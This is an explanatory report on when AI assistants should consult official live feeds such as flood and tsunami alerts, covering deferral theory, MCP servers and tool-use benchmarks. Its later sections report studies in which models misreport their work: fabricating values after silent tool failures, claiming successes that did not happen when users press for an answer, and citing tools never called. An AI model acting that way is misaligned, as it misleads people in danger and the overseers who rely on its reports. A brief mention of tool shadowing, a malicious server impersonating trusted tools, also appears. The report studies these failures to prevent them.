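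The decision rule extends an older idea from machine learning. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition system should refuse to classify an input. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and c for a refusal, and the most probable label has probability m. Answering has an expected penalty of 1 − m, so the system should refuse when m is at most 1 − c. If the penalty for refusing is 0.2, the system answers only when m is above 0.8. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule formally and lets the penalty for refusing vary from case to case.

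Chow's rule is the decision rule with q = 0 and L = 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only has to determine which side of the threshold a probability falls on. If the threshold is 0.003, a developer doesn't have to determine whether p is 0.05 or 0.3.

Showing that p is below 0.003 is much harder. If the true error rate were exactly 0.003, an assistant would still answer 1,000 test questions without a mistake about 5% of the time, so a developer needs roughly 1,000 answers with no errors to be reasonably confident. Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are exact, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says exact probabilities are impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues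 showed that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far from the true values, and that they proposed separate thresholds for different classes. For an assistant, the equivalent is a separate threshold for each topic.

Under Chow's rule, a system that refuses a case does not pass it to anyone else. In learning to defer, a line of research that dates from 2018, the system passes the case to an expert, who may also be wrong, and learns both how to answer and when to defer. If all errors are equally bad and consulting the expert carries no penalty, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*), or p ≥ q in the notation used here. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) treats refusal as the special case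 of a single expert with a constant penalty.

Most of this research assumes that the expert's reliability is fixed. Mou and colleagues dropped that assumption. They cited a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but only 71.70% in the late morning. Their system uses the expert's recent record to decide whether to defer, and it outperformed standard methods in tests with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time.

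Although an official feed doesn't tire as a human expert does, its q still changes over time. When a router setting kept the Kuril Islands tsunami watch off tsunami.gov in 2020, q for that site was briefly close to 1. Mou and colleagues' system can observe an expert's errors only on the cases it defers. Similarly, an assistant that calls a feed only for user questions can't detect failures between those calls. A developer can address this by sending the feed test requests every few minutes, even on days when no user question requires it.

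### Consulting a feed without adopting its answer

Standard learning to defer treats asking an expert and using its answer unchanged as a single decision. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*. Their example is a weather model that tracks daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Its forecast may be worth paying for only if the bias is then removed. Their system learns when to ask and how to correct each expert's answers. On four test datasets, it had lower total costs than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

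For an assistant, consulting means fetching the record and adopting means showing it as the answer. Fetching usually burdens the user much less, because it adds a moment's wait and nothing to read. If the burden is 0.05 for a fetch and 2 for a display, an assistant answering questions with L = 1,000 should fetch the record even if only about one in 950 composed answers is wrong. It can decide what to show after reading the record. It should display a flood warning for the user's address, but if the nearest warning is 200 miles away, a composed sentence is probably enough.

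The analogy does not extend to corrections. Montreuil and colleagues' system receives the true outcome after every forecast, so it can learn how far each expert tends to be off. An assistant seldom finds out whether a flood reached a user's house. Even if it did, it should not correct a declared fact such as a sheriff's road closure, which has no bias to remove.

### Why a model's confidence is a poor trigger

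Chow's rule suggests an easy approach, which is to estimate p from the model's confidence and hand off when confidence is low. This can work for facts that don't change. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compared 35 methods for deciding when to look something up, including 27 that measure the model's uncertainty, and found the uncertainty measures promising.

A model's confidence is unreliable for facts that changed after training because it reflects how well the training data supported an answer. If thousands of documents named the same football coach, the model will name that coach confidently, and its confidence won't change when the club hires someone else. In Elbadry and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, when the coach was Luis Enrique.

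Elbadry and colleagues tested six models on 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organization or owned a company. They compared methods for identifying facts that had changed since each model's training cutoff, using a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Measures of confidence, correctness and consistency scored between 0.49 and 0.56. A formula based on how often a fact had previously changed scored 0.71 without using the model, though it was no better than guessing for the 8% of questions about facts with no recorded change before the cutoff. A small classifier trained on the models' internal activity scored between 0.80 and 0.93.

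The practical gap was narrower. When each method was used to select 20% of the questions for lookup, the classifier caught 63% of the outdated answers, the history of changes 49%, and one measure of uncertainty 45%. None of these would be good enough for evacuation orders. The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and a company that rents a model through an API usually can't see its internal activity.

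Asking a model what it knows isn't a reliable way to decide when it should stop composing an answer. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about US economic data, share prices and interest rate decisions, with options such as "I know this value" and "I do not know this value". GPT-5 answered 76% of the harder questions correctly, but chose an "I know" option for only 38% of the full set. It answered correctly on 61% of the facts it said it didn't know, so a policy based on these replies would cause many needless handoffs.

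The opposite error occurred with Llama 3.3 70B. Its accuracy fell to chance for events after mid-2021, but it still claimed knowledge of events up to early 2023. Its developer gives December 2023 as the training cutoff, so handing off only questions about later events would also miss more than two years of facts that the model doesn't reliably have.

Models can also reject a true fact because it is new. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models on spotting fabricated citations. Four of them, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged real papers as fabricated more often when the papers were newer than most of the models' training data. The error rate rose by 35 to 62 percentage points. Gemini made the same kind of error when it called the Kamchatka earthquake a hoax.

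### Topic rules, classifiers and the model's own judgement

If confidence can't be used to decide when to hand off, the simplest alternative is a fixed list of topics, such as evacuation orders, weather warnings and drug doses, that always trigger a fetch. Anyone can read the list and predict what the assistant will do. But a list of keywords will trigger an unnecessary fetch for "What does a tsunami warning mean?" and miss "Should I be worried about the sea tonight?", which needs the feed.

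A trained classifier can recognize a question by its meaning. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) describes classifiers that use only features of the question, such as its type, its complexity and the Wikipedia page views of the things it names. Popularity would be a bad guide to when to hand off. It may indicate how much a model learned about Hawaii, but a tsunami warning for Hawaii is as new to the model as one for an obscure island.

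Classifiers make mistakes, so the threshold has to allow for them. Let s be the classifier's estimate of the probability that a question depends on a live alert. Suppose composed answers to such questions are wrong 2% of the time, L = 1,000, and a handoff has no benefit for other questions. The assistant should then hand off when s × (0.02 − 0.001) × 1,000 is more than 2, which means when s is above about 0.11. It should therefore hand off many questions that probably don't need it.

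*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) similarly argues that acting on weak evidence can do more harm than deferring needlessly. Its classifier chooses between "yes", "no" and "to be determined", and was right on 82.6% of 44,597 test cases. That accuracy would be far too low for evacuation questions if a developer always used the most likely label. Chandrasekaran recommends keeping the decision thresholds outside the model, as a recorded policy that an operator can change without retraining.

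*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental support for that advice. It compares models trained to decline questions with models whose answers pass through a separate confidence check. With a good confidence measure, the two approaches were about equally good at choosing which answers to withhold, and around 84% of the withheld answers were wrong. But the trained models answered at a roughly fixed rate. Retraining them with different rewards for declining changed that rate by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. A fixed rate is unsuitable for a deferral policy, which needs thresholds as far apart as 0.003 and 0.401. These were small models answering trivia, and larger ones might be easier to adjust.

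The last option is to let the assistant's model decide whether to call a tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with web search on 500 requests to describe people, places and other things from real chat logs. The last column shows the score the model would have got if it had searched only when searching turned out to help.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
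|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

For all seven models in the study, always searching scored at least as well as letting the model decide. Mistral Small never searched when left to decide. The hindsight column shows that good judgement about when to search would be valuable, but no real system can compare both outcomes before choosing.

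A question's wording also affects whether a model searches. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, found that GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast used search for nearly all questions about recent news that contained a cue such as "recent" or a year, but for only about 80% of those without one. "Is Creek Road open?" has no such cue, so a model may answer it without searching.

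Wu and colleagues used small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed help. For most models, these classifiers were more accurate than the model's own statements. Predicting whether a tool would help was much harder, because that depends on what the tool returns. Official feeds have an advantage over web search here, because a developer can measure a feed's reliability directly.

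These methods work best together. A short list of high-stakes topics can require a fetch, and a classifier with a low threshold can catch questions that the list misses. The model can add other fetches, but it shouldn't be able to cancel one that the list or the classifier requires.

### When a tool call makes the answer worse

Calling a tool for everything would also be a mistake. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that retrieval helps only if it removes more uncertainty than it adds. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where a model had the right identifier in memory, but the system used a wrong one returned by a search.

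In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-120B gave highly factual descriptions for 150 of the 500 requests without searching. When it had to search, 48 of those 150 descriptions got worse and 154 of the other 350 got better.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, tested 16 models for needless tool calls on grade-school arithmetic problems. They called a problem simple for a model if the model solved it at least half the time without tools. When tools were optional, the models averaged 0.93 calls per simple problem, and average accuracy on these problems fell by 3.29 to 14.48 percentage points, depending on the group of models. Gemini 3 fell from 98% to 86%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 improved slightly. On harder problems, tools raised the leading models' average accuracy from 16% to 46%.

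The sorting method probably exaggerates both effects. If the same runs were used to identify the simple problems and to set the baseline, some problems counted as simple because the model had solved them by luck, and its score on them would have fallen on a second attempt even without tools. But luck can hardly explain the number of needless calls. When Zeng and colleagues offered only irrelevant tools, the leading models still called one about 20% of the time.

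How often the models called tools had little to do with whether they could solve a problem alone. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems that it got right more than 90% of the time without help, but it often made no call on the problems where it did worst. Zeng and colleagues attribute this partly to models misjudging their own abilities and partly to training that rewards only a correct final answer and doesn't penalize wasted calls. Training one model on examples of correct answers with few tool calls cut its tool use by 82.8% and slightly raised its accuracy. Adding a reward for efficiency cut calls by more than 60% in two other models without reducing their accuracy.

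These fixes could be dangerous for live facts. The answer to an arithmetic problem never changes, so a model that solved it during training can safely rely on memory. But training on questions about flood warnings could teach a model to answer "no warning" without checking, because that answer is nearly always right. Developers who train a model to make fewer calls should exclude calls to official feeds from the efficiency reward, or make the penalty for a wrong, unchecked answer reflect the full harm of a false reassurance.

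## Calling the feed and using what it returns

An assistant that decides to fetch an official record can still get the answer wrong. It may request the wrong place or date, ignore the record it receives, or make up a value when the call fails. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models usually report a failure when the tool returns an error. They are much less reliable when the tool indicates success but returns nothing usable.

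### One call, step by step

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server wraps the feed and describes what it offers, a client inside the assistant's software passes messages, and the model selects what to request. Anthropic released the protocol in 2024, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot have since adopted it, according to FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data*. An offshoot of the non-profit Linux Foundation now maintains the standard.

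Suppose the Alder Weather Office runs an MCP server. At 5:30 p.m. on the day of the flood, someone in the house by the creek asks, "Is the flood warning still on?"

1. The client has already requested the server's list of tools. The list includes `active_alerts`, with a description ("official weather alerts in force at a point") and two inputs, latitude and longitude.
2. The model compares the question with the description and chooses the tool.
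3. The model fills in the inputs. The question doesn't mention a place, so it uses the location from the user's phone.
4. The server converts the call into a query to the weather office's API, receives the CAP messages, and checks which of them are live at that point.
5. The server returns the record to the client, which adds it to the model's input.
6. The model writes a reply, or the assistant's software displays the record.

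In step 3, the client sends this message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "active_alerts",
    "arguments": {"latitude": 39.05, "longitude": -105.20}
  }
}
```

In step 5, the server returns a record like this:

```json
{
  "status": "ok",
  "checked_at": "2026-08-14T17:30:00-06:00",
  "alerts": [{
    "identifier": "ALDER-FF-2",
    "issuer": "Alder Weather Office",
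    "event": "Flash Flood Warning",
    "flooding_expected_until": "2026-08-14T20:30:00-06:00",
    "instruction": "Stay away from the creek. Do not drive through water."
  }]
}
```

The model makes choices only in steps 2, 3 and 6, and ordinary code does the rest. If the server had forwarded both of the office's messages, the model would have had to work out that the second replaced the first. The server can also catch some of the model's mistakes. For example, if the model swaps the coordinates, the server can reject the call because a latitude of −105.20 is impossible.

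### Which public bodies run servers

The US Census Bureau has put an official MCP server on GitHub, with instructions for connecting it to an assistant. The server didn't yet cover all of the bureau's data when FedScoop reported on it in early 2026. In January 2026, the Government Publishing Office (GPO) announced its own server, which gives access to GovInfo, the official collection of federal statutes, congressional documents and Federal Register notices. GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* describes a public preview with basic search and retrieval, and says that any model making the same request will get the same response. Two assistants might still word their replies differently, but they would start from the same text.

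France's national data portal, data.gouv.fr, runs a server that anyone can use without restrictions, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Official data.gouv.fr MCP Server*. Recherche Data Gouv, the French catalogue of research data, has one too.

These servers mostly provide statistics and documents. The clearest official example for live warnings is from MET Norway, the Norwegian weather service. Its *Concepts* describes two tools, one for current alerts about dangerous weather in Norway and another for ten-day forecasts anywhere on Earth. MET Norway calls the server experimental and warns that tools may change names or disappear. Its *Terms of service* add that the data, and anything an AI system generates from it, may be wrong or misleading. A company building an emergency feature would need a backup, such as reading MET Norway's CAP feed directly.

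The US National Weather Service appears to offer only its ordinary API, so others have built MCP servers on it. MCPBundles' *Connect NWS Weather Alerts to any MCP client in minutes* advertises an independent server that finds alerts by state, county or zone. A server for German weather warnings is also unofficial, according to Glama's *dwd-mcp*.

An unofficial server can be useful if it makes its sources easy to check. data.public.lu's *Luxembourg MCP* (2026) describes an independent server that includes the address of the official source in every response. But a malicious server could divert a model's calls from a trusted server by copying the names and descriptions of its tools, an attack called tool shadowing. *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, by Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, recommends a central registry of vetted government servers, which would do for MCP roughly what WMO's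 register does for alert issuers.

More official servers may follow. From September to November 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) ran a competition for government employees to build them. GSA's *Model Context Protocol Server and AI Agent Government Hackathon* lists "graceful error handling" among the qualities judges look for, but the entries are prototypes that GSA will not release to the public.

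### The US Digital Corps pilot

Mendoza and colleagues were fellows of the US Digital Corps, which places early-career technologists in federal agencies. Their May 2026 report covers three rounds of tests they ran in summer 2025 on two federal datasets. CDC PLACES has health estimates for counties and smaller areas, and USAspending records federal grants, contracts and other awards.

In the first round, the fellows put 40 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, ten times each. Both assistants did well on questions about how the data works, scoring 93% and 88% for PLACES and 100% for USAspending, but they almost never found the right number. On PLACES, ChatGPT gave a wrong figure in 73% of its attempts and Gemini declined to answer in 63%.

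Many of ChatGPT's errors came from confusing the survey year with the release year. PLACES usually publishes figures two years after the survey, so the 2022 figures are in the 2024 release. When the fellows asked for 2022 figures, the models tended to look in the 2022 release. A tool can prevent this by taking the survey year as input and selecting the matching release.

In the second round, the fellows asked ChatGPT 12 of the questions in seven different ways. Naming the dataset or asking for sources hardly helped. When they asked it to write the API query instead, only 17% of its queries were valid. But when they pasted the API's response into the prompt, it gave the right answer nearly every time.

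In the third round, they built an MCP server for each dataset and tested Claude with and without them. Claude got every PLACES question right with the server and none without it. Of the 19 USAspending questions that the server covered, Claude got 17 fully right, one partly right, and one wrong because part of the USAspending API was down.

| Figure | Model | Round | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
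| 5% | GPT-4.1 (ChatGPT) | 1 | Finding numbers unaided |
| 0% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | Finding numbers unaided |
| 0% and 2.1% | Both of these | 1 | The same, for USAspending and PLACES respectively |
| 4.2% | GPT-4.1 | 2 | Finding numbers with better prompts |
| Nearly 100% | GPT-4.1 | 2 | Reading an API response in the prompt |
| 18% | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | Answering without the servers |
| 95% | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | Answering with the servers |

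In the first three rows, the results by model average 2.5% and the results by dataset average about 1%. These averages should be the same, because each dataset had six questions that asked for numbers. The fellows don't explain the difference, but the baseline was close to zero either way.

A bigger problem is how people have combined these figures. FedScoop compared the 0% and 2.1% with the 95%, but those results come from different models and different sets of questions. In the Digital Corps' own announcement, *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026) write that accuracy improved "by 95%". The fair comparison is between 18% and 95%, both from Claude. Even that isn't purely a test of finding data, because seven of the 19 USAspending questions were about definitions and methods, which Claude could often answer from ordinary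 web pages.

The near-perfect reading of API responses is encouraging, but the fellows had already picked out the right response. A model using a live feed also has to request the right record, so the 95% figure is a better guide to how well the whole process would work.

Newer models have replaced all three and may be better at searching government websites. The fellows also tried an assistant that could operate a web browser. It spent more than 16 minutes on a USAspending question, failed to apply the right filters and gave a wrong answer. Claude with the MCP server answered correctly in about a minute.

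With the servers, Claude also answered questions it should have declined. The fellows asked three USAspending questions that needed parts of the API they had left out of the server, and Claude often misused the tools it had and gave a wrong answer. Across both datasets, it declined in only 3.4% of trials. Without a server, it had declined every PLACES question and explained how to find the data. If the Alder office's server has only weather alerts, an assistant might misuse them to answer a question about Creek Road. The tool's description should therefore state that it doesn't cover road closures.

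### Skipped calls and ignored results

A model can fail to call a tool, or call it and ignore the result, and a count of right answers doesn't distinguish these errors. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separated them across 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. In the 750 tasks that required a tool, the tool returned a made-up value that contradicted what a model would probably remember, so the answer showed which value the model had used.

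Soni tested 19 models. The table shows the best, the worst and two from well-known developers, and its last column is calculated from Soni's figures.

| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped the call | Ignored the result | Invented details | Correct when it made the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% | 97.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% | 94.0% |
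| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.14% | 14.17% | 5.48% | 1.20% | 92.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% | 59.6% |

For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, skipped calls were more common than ignored results. That supports having software call the feed for the most serious topics instead of leaving the choice to the model. This would remove the largest source of error if models use records they didn't request as faithfully as those they did.

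Even so, Grok-4.3 misused about 2% of the results it received, while the decision rule for evacuation questions allowed material errors in at most 0.2% of rewritten answers. The tasks were deliberately hard, since most real records don't contradict the model's memory, although a tsunami warning usually does.

The rate of ignored results also varied by subject. Among the models that rarely called tools needlessly, the typical rate was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity, by a strict automatic check. Soni suggests that models may have stronger expectations about share prices and company values, but cautions that the finance tasks may have been easier to get wrong.

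Two more models, which Soni left out of the ranking, made no valid calls on the tasks that needed a tool, though faulty test software may have lost one model's calls. Some of their answers still listed a tool as the source and gave plausible figures, much like Gemini's claim to have "re-verified" the tsunami alert. An assistant's software, rather than the model, should add the source line, and only when its log contains a completed call.

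### When the tool returns nothing usable

In Soni's tests, the tools always worked. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when tools fail. The researchers wrote 1,024 requests for exact values, such as a bank balance or the status of a flight, in 16 fictional computer systems. The model had to call a tool, but the tool never returned a usable value, however often the model tried.

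They counted a reply as dishonest if it stated a value that the result didn't support or gave a false reason for not answering, such as "I am not able to access account balances". The main results come from 688 requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced with newer models. They instructed the model to base its answers on what the tool returned, as a company might.

| Failure | Status from the tool | Dishonest replies |
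|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| Result cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| Needed field missing | OK | 14.0% |
| Outdated information | OK | 18.6% |
| Unreadable value | OK | 23.3% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | OK | 45.3% |

The last six rows are unsignalled failures, in which the tool reports success but returns nothing usable. The model's responses were dishonest in about 19% of these cases and in none of the 172 where the tool reported an error. With a sample of that size, the true rate for reported errors could still be as high as about 1.7%.

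The 45.3% is less alarming than it looks, because it counts replies that merely repeat the damaged text as fabrications, and few people would believe that their balance was "#Zx!!". Outdated information is a more serious problem for official feeds, since an old warning or an old all clear looks like a current one. Reading missing data as "none", which Sethi and colleagues also observed, is more serious too, because an assistant that does this with an alert feed will tell people that no warning exists.

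Sethi and colleagues then required the model to begin every reply with either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. The share of dishonest replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 replies, 92 improved and one got worse. Telling the model to check the result without giving it a way to declare failure left 6.54% of replies dishonest. The status line may work because it gives the model something acceptable to write when it has no answer. None of the nine software kits for building AI agents that Sethi and colleagues examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

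Software can also read the line easily. When the model wrote FAILED, the rest of its reply was honest more than 99% of the time, but it fabricated an answer in nearly half of the cases where it left the line out. Software should therefore treat a missing line as a failure and hold the reply back.

There are two reasons for caution. With the standard instructions from CrewAI, one of the software kits, the line reduced dishonest replies only from 28.29% to 6.09%. Because every tool in the benchmark failed, the results also can't show whether the line makes a model reject good data, such as by writing FAILED over a valid flood warning.

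The researchers also ran part of the test on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. All three fabricated more often when instructed to rely on the tool's output. Another Gemini model graded the replies, and the researchers compared its grades with a person's for only 30 of them.

### Users who demand an answer

Models don't always admit that a tool failed, even when they can see the error. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 tasks in which the tool failure was visible. In 22.8% of replies, the models still claimed a success that hadn't happened, which seems to contradict the zeros in Sethi and colleagues' table.

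The difference probably comes from what the users asked for. In a fifth of the tasks, the user insisted that the model choose between fixed answers, and in another fifth, the user wanted it to hide the failure. The three models that Zhu and colleagues tested first falsely claimed success in 85% of the forced-choice tasks. Those tasks account for 17 percentage points of the three models' overall rate of 28.5%, and requests to hide the failure account for most of the rest. The rate was close to zero when requests were neutral or merely urgent. The tasks also differed in content, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

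People in danger are likely to ask yes-or-no questions. Someone watching water rise can reasonably ask, "Just tell me yes or no, is there a warning?", but if the feed is down, the assistant can't safely give either answer.

Zhu and colleagues compared three sets of instructions. The first called only for accurate and helpful answers. The second barred the model from claiming anything it hadn't observed. The third required it to fill in four fields, for status, evidence, limitation and next action. The table gives the share of replies in which the model falsely claimed success.

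| Model | Basic instructions | Told to be transparent | Four fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

Newer and more capable models were not more honest under the basic instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 did worst, and Llama 3.1 8B, by far the weakest model in Soni's ranking, did best. But Claude improved greatly once its instructions mentioned the problem.

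People who graded all 3,600 replies judged 98.8% of those with the four fields useful, compared with 74.9% of those written under the basic instructions. At Alder Creek, the assistant might say that the check failed, that the weather office's server did not respond, that it therefore can't tell whether a warning is in force, and that the user should stay away from the creek and call the office. This is far more useful than a refusal. But Zhu and colleagues, like Sethi and colleagues, tested only failed tools, so neither study measured how often such instructions make good answers worse.

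### Results that look complete

The closest thing to a repeat of these experiments is *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (November 2026). Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford gave four models 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, then made one of the tools fail. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The models fabricated an answer in 17.3% of 2,100 runs. The rate was highest, at 38.3%, when the tool returned only part of the data. In one case, a model added up half of the rows in a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the computer denied access to a file, the models reported the failure or gave no answer in 78.1% of runs and fabricated an answer in 15.3%. Error messages help a great deal, but they don't always prevent fabrication in longer tasks.

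To check that the data caused the difference, Kaynar and colleagues made the same tool fail at the same point and changed only what it returned. Fabrication occurred in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial.

This seems at odds with Sethi and colleagues' finding that cut-off results were the least harmful of the unsignalled failures. But the results in their tests were cut off before the requested value, so the model could detect that it was missing. With half a revenue table, a model can still calculate a total. The danger seems to depend on whether a damaged result looks complete.

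Instructions don't solve this. When Kaynar and colleagues told the models to report missing data and never make up a value, fabrication fell after access errors but not after partial data, where it went from 38% to 40%, because a model can't report a gap it hasn't noticed. They also added a second, stronger model and code that compared the answer with the tools' output. These cut fabrication overall from 17.3% to 10.8%, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for partial data, because a total based on half the rows still matches the rows the model received.

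An alert feed can fail in the same way. If it lists its alerts on two pages and the server fetches only the first, the assistant may find a heat advisory and tell the user that it is the only alert in force. The reply would match the data the assistant received but omit the flash flood warning on page two. Mendoza and colleagues found that Claude's desktop app seemed to limit tool results to about one megabyte. A limit like this could cut off part of a national alert feed during a major storm, when the feed is longest and losing part of it would be most dangerous.

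### What a feed should return

Sethi and colleagues propose turning unsignalled failures into signalled ones before they reach the model. They haven't tested this, but Kaynar and colleagues' comparison of partial data and denials supports it. The MCP server is a good place to do this because it receives the whole response and runs the same checks every time. The protocol already lets a server mark a result as an error, and a code sample in Glama's *no weather forecast* does so with the `isError` field.

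The server can do its job properly only if the publisher includes enough information in the feed.

| Possible failure | What the server should do | What the publisher should provide |
|---|---|---|
| The feed has stopped updating | Compare its last update with a maximum age | A time stamp that advances even when no alert changes |
| Some records are missing | Fetch every page and count the records | The total number of records |
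| A value is damaged or redacted | Check each value against the allowed ones | A published list of fields and allowed values |
| A field has a new name | Report an error if a required field is missing | Version numbers and notice of changes |
| The service is down or refuses the call | Retry if that might help, then report an error | Error codes that separate brief faults from lasting ones |

The time stamp matters most for warnings. An alert feed may be empty on a quiet day, with no recent message to show that it is working. A time stamp for the whole feed lets the server distinguish a quiet day from a broken connection. MET Norway also publishes example alerts that don't expire until 2034, which developers can use in calm weather to check that their software reads alerts correctly.

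Suppose the Alder office's feed stopped updating at 4:10 p.m., just after the first warning. At 5:30 the server could return this:

```json
{
  "status": "failed",
  "reason": "The feed has not updated since 4:10 p.m.",
  "checked_at": "2026-08-14T17:30:00-06:00",
  "next_step": "Call the Alder Weather Office."
}
```

A failed result has no `alerts` field, because an empty list would suggest that there are no warnings and an old warning would look current. The assistant's software should respond to "failed" with a fixed sentence that the model can't change, such as "I couldn't check for warnings at Alder Creek." Then a user who demands a yes or no can't push the model into inventing one. The status line and the four fields still help with failures that the server's checks miss.

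However, hiding the old data also hides the 4:10 p.m. warning, which was real, and the creek is still flooding. The software could show that warning below the fixed sentence, with its time of issue and a note that the situation may have changed. It should not show an old all clear, which could send someone into the flood.

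## Empty results and missing coverage

An error message gives the assistant a problem to report. An empty list is harder to handle because it is the correct result on nearly every day of the year, but a faulty check can also produce it. If someone at Alder Creek asks about floods and the software finds no alert, there may be no warning in force. It is also possible that the feed doesn't cover the creek, that the feed is down, or that the software never checked. An assistant that answers "there are no warnings" in all four cases will usually be right, so the mistake is hard to notice until there is a flood.

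### Four states and the right reply to each

| State | What the software can establish | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| None in force | It checked a current feed that covers this place and hazard, and found no live alert | "The Alder Weather Office had no flood warning in force for your address at 5:30 p.m." |
| Not covered | The feed, or the request sent to it, leaves out this place or hazard | "I can't check flood warnings for that area. This is the office that issues them." |
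| Feed down | The call failed, or the feed has stopped updating | "I couldn't check for flood warnings. Call the Alder Weather Office." |
| Not checked | The log contains no call | Check now. If that is impossible: "I haven't checked for flood warnings." |

The assistant reports an absence of warnings only when the state is "none in force". It names the issuer, hazard, place and time because the check supports nothing broader, and it doesn't tell the user they are safe. The software should start with "not checked" and change to "none in force" only when it has evidence for every part of that state. It can determine the state from the log and the list of covered places, so the language model doesn't have to guess.

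*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents hold back when they should, makes a similar distinction. If the available tools can't do a task, the agent should say so, and if a necessary tool keeps failing, it should report the failure. An agent fails the test if it works around the failure and presents its result as complete. An assistant that handles alerts can still try a second official channel if it names that channel and says the usual check failed.

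How much an empty result should reassure anyone depends on how likely the check was to find a warning. Let w be the chance that a warning is in force when someone asks, and f the chance that the check would miss it. If the check never invents warnings, the chance that one is in force despite an empty result is

wf / (wf + 1 − w)

Suppose the chance that a warning is in effect, w, is 2%. If the check misses one warning in 1,000, an empty result lowers that chance to about one in 49,000. If the feed doesn't cover the place, the check misses every warning (f is 1) and the chance stays at 2%. Both w and f are likely to rise during a storm. If w is 30% and f is 5%, the chance of a warning after an empty result is about 2%, the same as on an ordinary day without checking.

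### How software mixes the states up

Commercial alert services combine feeds from several countries, but their coverage has gaps. Xweather's *Alerts* lists India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea, Mexico, the US, Canada, Europe and Australia. Japan and Indonesia aren't on the list, so an empty result for Jakarta wouldn't show that there are no alerts there. A service can also return an empty list without giving a reason. HERE's *Severe weather alerts*, for example, describes an empty array as the result when no alerts are present. A developer should therefore check the user's location against the coverage list before calling the service.

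Gaps can also occur inside a covered country. The National Weather Service ties some alerts to counties and others to forecast zones, and it warns that this creates the "potential for a user query to miss some or all alerts." Tornado watches have county codes but no polygon, so a program that tests only polygons will discard all of them.

The National Weather Service has also had at least three widespread communication failures in recent months. During deadly Midwestern storms in August 2026, warnings arrived up to 20 minutes late except on the government's weather radio, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Weather Warnings Delayed By Software Glitch Amid Deadly Midwest Storms* (2026). On 5 September the agency lost communications nationwide for more than 90 minutes, and its Lake Charles office in Louisiana wrote that it was "presently unable to disseminate warnings" (Gerard, *NWS suffers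 another nationwide comms outage during active thunderstorms*, 2026). On 13 November the agency reported nationwide internet problems, and people in Southern California risked seeing outdated forecasts or none (*Weather Service Reports Nationwide Internet Outage*, 2026).

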